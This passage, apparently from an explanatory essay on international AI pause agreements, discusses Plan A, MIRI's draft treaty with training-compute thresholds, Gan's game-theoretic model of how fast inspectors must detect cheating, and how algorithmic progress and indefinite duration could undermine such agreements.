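Davidson also doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. The fear of retaliation that discourages an attack in nuclear deterrence would here discourage China from punishing a violation.

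Davidson would start by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. However, stolen software is easier to hide than a data centre, so slow software progress could help secret projects more than chip production would. Davidson is unsure which route is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A as a whole.

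*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree to ban it. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better structure. That is a reason to sign the deal, but it does little to show that the deal would last until 2040, since any serious dispute could end it.

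The same critic fears surveillance, because governments could read most of what people ask AI to do. The author replied that other plans, except a full stop, would be worse in this respect, and that Plan A could allow much more private use.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop AI development before any system can automate AI research. Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

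| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban on further training of an existing model begins at 10²³ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train even that model again. Companies could keep selling the models they already had.

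Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would make a banned training run on unmonitored chips very slow.

The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They acknowledge that a handful of people working on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

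If someone reports a suspicious site, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the council decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country's intelligence agencies would still watch the other country, and the draft forbids either side from interfering with satellites and similar monitoring methods.

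The agreement has no end date and could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. It could also collapse if a country outside it caught up or a member feared that another was secretly building superintelligence.

The MIRI researchers argue that governments should not wait to pause, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. They accept that a shorter pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident it would be long enough. They also doubt that early AI systems would be capable or trustworthy enough to finish the alignment work quickly.

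The researchers considered a more serious weakness of their plan. A country that still has its chips could break the agreement and move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. The researchers chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection.

### Gan's agreement clock

How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on how fast a cheating country could advance. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan supposes that the leader and the follower in the earlier two-country scenario both pause capability research. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has a 12-month response window in which to discover the violation and restart its own research.

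Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats after a year has four times as many as it had at the start and needs only 8.6 months. The response window has shrunk by more than a quarter, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. As in the earlier example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if inspectors catch it and the race resumes. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

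When the window is shorter, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, and faster monitoring costs more. The third column of the table shows how long inspectors could take, on average, to find a violation.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to find a violation | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
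| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Each country's payoff would be 1.0 without an agreement. The payoff from cooperating falls to that level at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them.

Changes to the terms or the assumptions move this date considerably.

| Case | Cooperation can last until |
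|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes a long pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. Gan's simulation suggests that such research would cut the risk during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement effectively lasts the full 36 months, because after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up.

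Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence about how governments value them, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that there are no false alarms and that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the simulation, however, a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still be the first to surpass human experts in every field. A 32 percent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

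The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. If the global risk is 80 percent, as in the takeoff scenario, rather than the game's 40 percent, and cooperation is correspondingly safer, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the follower would not believe the leader's threat to restart.

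The most reliable result is that the response window shrinks if chips accumulate, so an inspection schedule that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third.

### A slower takeoff and more equal rivals

In an appendix, Gan doubles the takeoff period from 18 months to 36 to test whether slower progress would give an agreement more time.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
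|---|---|---|
| Response window after 24 months of pause | 5.74 months | 5.80 months |
| Cooperation can last until | Month 18.9 | Month 19.1 |
| With matched safety research | Month 25.5 | Month 31.7 |
| Global risk if both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Global risk after a 24-month joint pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Global risk after a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The slower takeoff lengthens the basic agreement by less than a week, because the follower's initial catch-up time is still 12 months and chips accumulate as fast as before. But it makes matched safety research more valuable. After a 36-month pause, 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk come from the follower, which does less safety research than the leader. If the follower did as much as the leader, the total risk would fall to 1.5 percent.

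Gan assumes that the leader's full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk in both takeoff scenarios, even though its researchers have twice as long to learn in the slower one. The systems in the slower scenario must therefore be more dangerous to begin with, so the higher risks in the right-hand column do not show that a slow takeoff is itself more dangerous. If a slow takeoff made the systems safer, the right-hand column could have the lower risks.

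Slower progress therefore helps governments mainly by giving them more warning before they sign an agreement. Long timelines may shorten the agreement itself if they narrow the gap between the rivals. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the response window starts at the 4.4 months mentioned earlier, and the agreement cannot begin at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. It can begin at half that cost, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

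Slower chip growth would help much more. In Plan A, compute grows by only 1.3 to 2 times a year after 2034, while in Gan's model it grows fourfold. Suppose that when a pause starts, each of two equal countries would need 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive lead. With fourfold growth, cooperation lasts 12.4 months. With growth of 1.6 times a year, the same formula gives about 32 months, or 69 months if monitoring costs half as much. On these assumptions, Plan A's five-year pause could hold only with the cheaper monitoring. The formula leaves out the threat to destroy data centres, which would make cheating less attractive if countries believed it.

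### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Even with a fixed number of chips, a compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. The MIRI researchers cite the same threefold yearly improvement as the earlier examples. At that rate, after 4.2 years a developer could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, and would not need approval. After five years, 16 unmonitored H100s could do the same work in about three days. If AI sped up algorithm research enough to raise the improvement to 40-fold a year, as in the earlier example, developers could do this work without approval after about 15 months.

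Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. The MIRI researchers consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they also want to restrict the research.

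Plan A's estimate for secret projects depends on the same rate of progress. If a country hid 1.5 percent of its chips, algorithms would have to become 67 times as efficient before the hidden chips could match a training run on all its chips. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled every year, and ten years only if progress slowed to about 1.5-fold a year. This simple calculation leaves out the growth of chips, but it suggests that Plan A's decade of safety depends on slowing algorithmic progress.

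Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether open research would make a slowdown harder to keep up. One wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods, because most past progress came from researchers publishing their discoveries. Another asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else, since each could then use it in secret. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

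Supporters of compute limits have some evidence that small projects are not close to the frontier. The largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A defender of the plan discussed in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued in the discussion under that post that sudden breakthroughs needing little compute have been rare. But that record comes from a period when developers could buy more chips. Under a strict limit, they would have much more reason to look for methods that need few chips.

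### A pause that never ends

An agreement could also last too long. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree before the limits can rise permanently, so either could keep the pause in place. A country that expected to lose a renewed race would have good reason to refuse. The conditions for lifting the pause may also be hard to satisfy, because researchers cannot test an alignment method on a superintelligence while building one is banned.

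The MIRI researchers reply that the present race carries a greater risk of permanent tyranny, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a strong argument for accepting some new government powers, but not for making the pause hard to end. Alexander expects the other dangers of waiting, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, to outweigh the danger from AI only after decades.

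The fear that a pause will last forever partly conflicts with the fear that it will soon collapse. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year would have an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years, while one with a 1 percent chance each year would have a 61 percent chance. Both fears are reasonable if an agreement is most likely to break down in its early years. An agreement that survived its first decade would have an established agency and staff with an interest in continuing it, and fewer people would remember how to build frontier models.

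Governments could set the pause to expire unless both countries renewed it every few years. Neither country could then prolong it alone, but the one more eager to race could end it by refusing to renew, even if nobody had solved alignment.
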